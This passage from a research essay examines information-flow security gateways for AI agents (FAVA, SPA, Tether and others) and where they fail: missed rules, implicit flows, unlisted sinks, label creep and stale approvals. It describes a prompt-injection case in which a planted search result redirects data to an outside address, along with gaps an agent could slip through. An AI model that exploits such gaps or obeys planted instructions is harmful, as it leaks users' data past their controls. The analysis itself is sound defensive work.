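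Repeating the main test would require FAVA's labels as well as its code, because OpenAgentSafety and OctoBench score what an agent does during a task rather than using a single decision to allow or block.

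## What can go wrong when the solver's answer is correct?

FAVA made 76 wrong decisions on its 801 test cases, 69 of them false blocks. Zhang and colleagues trace these errors to the facts in the graph and conclude that future work should improve extraction rather than change the solver's rule. This conclusion fits the errors they describe, but better extraction wouldn't remove every difference between the graph and the world.

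### Errors in extraction

In a coding case called agents-inkline-type-guard, the repository had its own rules about tests and exports. The language model missed them when it extracted the Permission IR, and FAVA allowed an action it should have blocked. Suppose the missing rule required tests before a commit, and the agent hadn't run any. The rule would make the query unsat, but without it nothing conflicts with granting the commit, so the solver correctly returns sat.

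The gateway's other safeguard, the risk marking in the Permission IR, didn't stop the action either, so the model must have marked the task as benign. Both safeguards depend on how the same model interprets the same text, so one misinterpretation can make both fail.

Evidence spans don't help much here, because they point only to rules that the model found. A better remedy would make the extractor either turn each sentence of the instruction file into an entry or mark it as containing no rule. A reviewer could then see which sentences the model had rejected. The file usually stays the same from one task to the next, so someone could review its rules once and add them to the policy. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested anything like this.

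The opposite error occurred in safety-abusive-apology, where the agent formatted an apology that quoted an offensive remark supplied by the user. FAVA treated the quotation as new harmful content and blocked the chat message. The graph could instead record that the remark came from the user, and the policy could treat quoted abuse differently from abuse the agent wrote.

That exception makes sense only for some labels. A quoted password is as useful to a thief as the original, so it must keep its "secret" label. Even for insults, the origin of the words is not enough to decide whether the exception should apply, because a user can quote a remark in order to repeat it.

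Zhang and colleagues also found cases in which the model chose the right label but treated a safe local operation as an external sink. They don't give an example, but suppose an agent that has read a password from .env saves a draft in a local folder called "outbox". If the extraction step records this as net:send, the solver finds a path from the password to the network and returns unsat. That answer is correct for the graph, even though the draft stays on the computer.

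Ordinary code can often determine where a call goes. Zhou and Zhang describe AC4A, a system in which each application provides functions that take a call and its arguments and return the permissions the call needs. For the draft, such a function would return a single permission, to write one file. It would also have to account for whether another program automatically sends whatever appears in that folder.

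### Operations that no list names

A graph can also record an external action as local. FAVA's rule against sending secrets applies to actions that request a capability matching `net:*`. Suppose a tool called `publish_note` posts text to a website, but its entry in the graph requests no network capability. The constraint then holds whatever label the text carries, so the solver finds no violation of the rule.

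*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) explains why such omissions are easy to make. Agent frameworks often put powerful operations behind tool wrappers, plugins, remote tools, or functions that the program registers while it runs, so a search for familiar low-level calls may miss them. Cui's tool, AgentSecGraph, reads an agent's source code before the agent runs and collects evidence about each sensitive operation, including where its inputs come from and what checks might restrict it.

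AgentSecGraph also starts from a predefined list, despite the paper's title. It looks for operations in categories such as running commands, accessing files and controlling a browser, then adds context to each match. It doesn't analyze operations outside those categories, so the paper can't show how many operations the usual lists miss.

The tool found 23,866 operations to examine in 67 open-source repositories. It found evidence connecting an input to the operation for 84% of file writes, but only 11% of calls to external tools and 2% of browser actions. Data often leaves a run through external tools and browsers, so the evidence was weakest where a gateway would particularly need it. Cui cautions that these percentages describe the analyzer and don't measure how common vulnerabilities are.

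The paper makes a stronger case that an operation's name isn't enough to judge it. In its example, three tools contain the same call to run a command. One passes the agent's input to the command, another first replaces the input with a fixed value, and the third checks the input against a list of allowed values. A list of sinks treats all three alike. Of the 22 sensitive behaviours Cui reproduced in controlled tests, one was a confirmed vulnerability, one awaited disclosure, and 20 had protections that held under the tested conditions. The paper is a preprint and hasn't been peer reviewed.

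A gateway is safest if it assumes that an unfamiliar tool can reach every sink until someone describes what the tool does. Zhou and Zhang propose describing tools with effect contracts, which list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make. Someone has to keep these contracts up to date, because a tool may start forwarding its input to an outside service without any change to its name or arguments.

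### When a secret decides what happens

Suppose an agent reads a confidential sales forecast and sends a business partner the message "Please call me" only if the forecast shows a loss. The message contains nothing from the forecast, but a partner who knows this condition learns that the forecast shows a loss. The partner also learns that it shows no loss when no message arrives.

This is an implicit flow, and *SPA* can catch it when the condition is written in the plan. Its checker keeps a label called pc, for "program counter", which starts with the label of the user's request. Inside a branch, the new label is

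```
pc′ = pc ⊔ label(condition)
```

where ⊔ takes the more confidential of the two labels. Every step in the branch combines pc′ with the labels of its own inputs.

For the message to the partner, the calculation is

```
label(condition)  = confidential                    it depends on the forecast
pc′               = public ⊔ confidential = confidential
label(text)       = public                          "Please call me"
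label(send step)  = confidential ⊔ public = confidential
```

The messaging tool accepts only public data, so SPA rejects the plan. SPA applies the same label to both branches because it can't determine in advance which will run. The whole plan fails before it starts, so the partner can't learn anything from either the message or its absence.

FAVA can't do this when the decision happens inside the language model. If the runtime treats everything in the model's context as an input to each later call, the message gets the forecast's label and the solver blocks it. But when the agent decides to send nothing, the gateway has no action to check.

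Implicit flows also matter when information is untrusted rather than secret. Cai and colleagues describe an agent that normally passes search results to a tool that runs code. An attacker plants an instruction in a search result, telling the agent to submit all results to an outside address first, so the agent calls a different tool. The attacker's text determined where the data went, even though it may not appear in the data sent.

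To handle this kind of influence, SPA also gives every value an integrity label. A value computed from several inputs gets the label of the least trustworthy one, and an action can require a minimum integrity level. This blocks a payment to an account number that an attacker put in an invoice, but it also blocks payment of an honest invoice unless the policy already marks its source as trusted.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-5.4-nano as the model, these checks reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. About 81% of plans reached execution without the checks and about 37% with them. In a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

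The measured benefit of the label checks was small because SPA's planner never receives tool results, so most injected instructions can't change the plan. On the original benchmark, 4 of 949 attacks succeeded without the checks, and none succeeded with them. A test with attacks aimed at tool arguments might show a larger benefit.

Most rejections came from untrusted tool output reaching an action that required trusted input. The paper doesn't give a separate figure for implicit flows, so the lost tasks can only be attributed to the scheme as a whole. The paper suggests setting trust requirements for individual arguments, or raising a value's trust level after it passes a specific check. An agent could then use an outside document for the wording of a payment note but not for the account number.

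### Once the model has seen a secret

Once a secret is in a language model's context, any later output may depend on it, as in the status example. A gateway can label everything the model produces afterwards as secret, which blocks harmless work. Or it can label only outputs that show some trace of the secret, which lets through outputs that depend on the secret without showing it.

Cai and colleagues compare the two approaches using Fides, an earlier system that follows labels along the paths between tools. Fides flags a research agent that reads a web page and writes a report, even if nothing sensitive from the page reaches the report. On their benchmark, Fides scored 0.52 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed flows, while their own system, NeuroTaint, scored 0.93. False alarms account for only part of the gap, because Fides also misses some implicit flows and flows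 between sessions. A gateway could not use NeuroTaint, however, because it works only on finished logs.

For a gateway protecting passwords or medical records, labeling everything is the better default. How much useful work is lost then depends on how often secrets enter the context, which careful design can reduce.

An agent can often reuse information that its planner has never read. SPA's planner receives only a description of each stored result, such as "the invoice details from Monday", and writes a step that retrieves the value during execution. If the plan needs something extracted from the text, a separate model with no access to tools reads it. Without the label checks, later requests retrieved the right stored result in 95.4% of the cases where one existed, and in 80.1% of all cases, including those where the earlier request had failed to store anything.

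### Labels accumulate

FAVA never removes a label from the graph of a run, and a model's context rarely becomes less sensitive as it grows. Labels therefore accumulate, which security researchers call label creep. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls, one of which reads a secret at a random point. If that call and every later one have the label, an average of 10.5 calls will have it. In a longer session where each call has an independent 2% chance of bringing in a secret, the chance that the context still contains no secret is 36% after 50 calls and 2% after 200.

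Dividing the work among several agents can slow the spread of labels, because each agent has its own context. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested how far this helps in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They used a simulator with no language model. Each simulated task is a random set of tool calls, some of which need the results of others. Certain calls introduce a "high-sensitivity" label. Labels can't be removed, so any agent that receives labeled data keeps the label for the rest of the task and passes it on with everything it sends.

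The paper compares several ways of connecting the agents. In a mesh, every agent can contact every other directly. In a star, messages go through a central coordinator, which collects labels and passes them to agents that didn't need the sensitive data. The baseline for each task links two agents directly if and only if they need to exchange results.

The main measure is

```
utility loss = calls that introduce or run under the high label / all calls
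```

With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the loss was about five percentage points above the baseline in the star layout, about four in the hierarchy and about three in the ring, while the mesh matched the baseline. Across nine layouts, the loss fell almost steadily as the share of possible direct links rose (rank correlation –0.96).

Using more agents also reduced the loss, but gave administrators more links to monitor. A mesh of five agents has 10 links, and a mesh of 20 has 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped in every layout. For example, one agent could handle all the banking calls so that the others never received account data.

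Even the baseline lost some utility, because a call that needs sensitive data always has the label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone can't solve the problem and that agents also need declassification, a controlled way to remove labels.

"Utility loss" here counts labeled calls, including many that a gateway would allow. For example, FAVA's rule against sending secrets still lets an agent with a secret in its context write local files. The tasks were random graphs, so the percentages may not apply to real work. The general result is easier to believe, because it follows from the assumption that labels spread and never disappear. It supports keeping sensitive tools separate and starting a new session when the next task doesn't need the old data.

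### Evidence that goes out of date

As printed, FAVA's rule about tests stays satisfied even if the agent edits the code after the tests pass. This conclusion comes only from reading the formula. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss later edits, and their prototype may handle them in a way the paper doesn't describe.

A fact such as tests_passed_since_last_edit would fix this, but it needs a precise definition. If the agent edits a file while the tests are running, the tests may have covered the old version. The fact should therefore be true only if the latest test run passed and no edit came after that run started.

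The repair leaves everything in the graph, including the record of the earlier tests, and changes only how that record affects later commits. Another edit can make the fact false but never true, so it can't turn a refusal into an approval.

The fact still depends on the graph containing every edit. If the agent runs a script that rewrites a source file, the graph may show only a shell command. The gateway can avoid this by hashing the code when the tests start and comparing the result with a hash of the code in the commit. If the hashes differ, the tests covered another version, whatever caused the change. The hash should leave out temporary files that the tests create, because they would change the hash even when the code stayed the same.

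Approvals can go out of date in the same way. If Dana approves a status report and the agent then adds a paragraph, she hasn't approved the version it will post. A hash could tie her approval to the text she read. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording which version of a permission authorized each operation and checking that nobody has withdrawn it since. Withdrawing a permission can prevent another attempt, but it may come too late for an action in progress, and it can't recall a message that has already arrived.

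### What users still have to trust

The solver doesn't check everything that FAVA's guarantee depends on. Zhang and colleagues assume that the gateway observes every security-relevant effect before it happens, that tools do nothing beyond their granted capabilities, and that the policy translation and sanitizer specifications are correct.

A translation can lose a restriction even when each component works properly. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The written policy records both limits, but the system then issues a credential that simply permits sending mail. If the agent tries to write to Bob, the mail service accepts the credential, because it is genuine and the service knows nothing about Alice. Zhou and Zhang state the missing condition as

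```
α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧
```

P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and E gives the effects they allow. The function α translates those effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ contains everything the policy permits. The condition requires the implementation to allow nothing outside the policy, and a message to Bob violates the condition.

Software can check this in advance if both sides use a sufficiently simple language and the tool descriptions are complete. FAVA's capability format could include the recipient too, since it already includes the path in requests such as file:write:/tmp/x. The mail service, or the gateway before it, would then have to enforce that limit.

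A trusted sanitizer can also fail. For example, a redaction function that detects passwords by their format can miss an access key in a .env file if the key has a format that the function doesn't check for. Testing the function on files with planted secrets would reveal some of these failures. A narrower output is safer, such as a count of failed tests instead of a redacted copy of the whole log.

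A narrow output limits how much information escapes, but it doesn't establish who may make a decision. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a source that can answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release. The answer reveals almost nothing, yet it can determine whether a confidential document leaves the organisation, so the gateway must still check that the source has authority to approve the release.

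The state that the solver checked can also change before the agent acts. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorizes the purchase of one item, and an agent delegates the purchase to two other agents. If each has permission to buy one, together they can buy two without either exceeding its limit. To prevent this, the gateway needs a shared record of the remaining allowance, and it must check and reserve that allowance in a single step that nothing can interrupt. If a purchase request times out, the reservation should stay in place until the shop confirms whether the order went through.

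For a file, the gateway can avoid the race by saving the contents it checked and sending that copy. Tether, by Sistla and colleagues, does something similar for network requests. A local proxy holds each request, including its address and contents, while the monitor decides whether to allow it, then forwards or drops it. The proxy protects that request but doesn't coordinate limits between agents.

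FAVA treats a shell command as a single sink. Tether's isolated runs are also the best available remedy for this, because they show which files and addresses the command uses. They still can't stop attacks that break no flow rule, such as malicious code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit.

Tether adds trusted parts of its own, including the operating system's kernel, the software that records system calls, the isolated file system, the network proxy and the code that interprets their records. Sistla and colleagues test the interpreting code by generating random chains of file operations whose correct labels they know. They carry out each step with a randomly chosen method, such as an ordinary copy, a pipe between programs or a direct transfer inside the kernel. If Tether misses a flow, its final labels or its decision can differ from the expected result. These tests can expose mistakes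 in how Tether interprets commands, but they can't prove that it interprets every command correctly.
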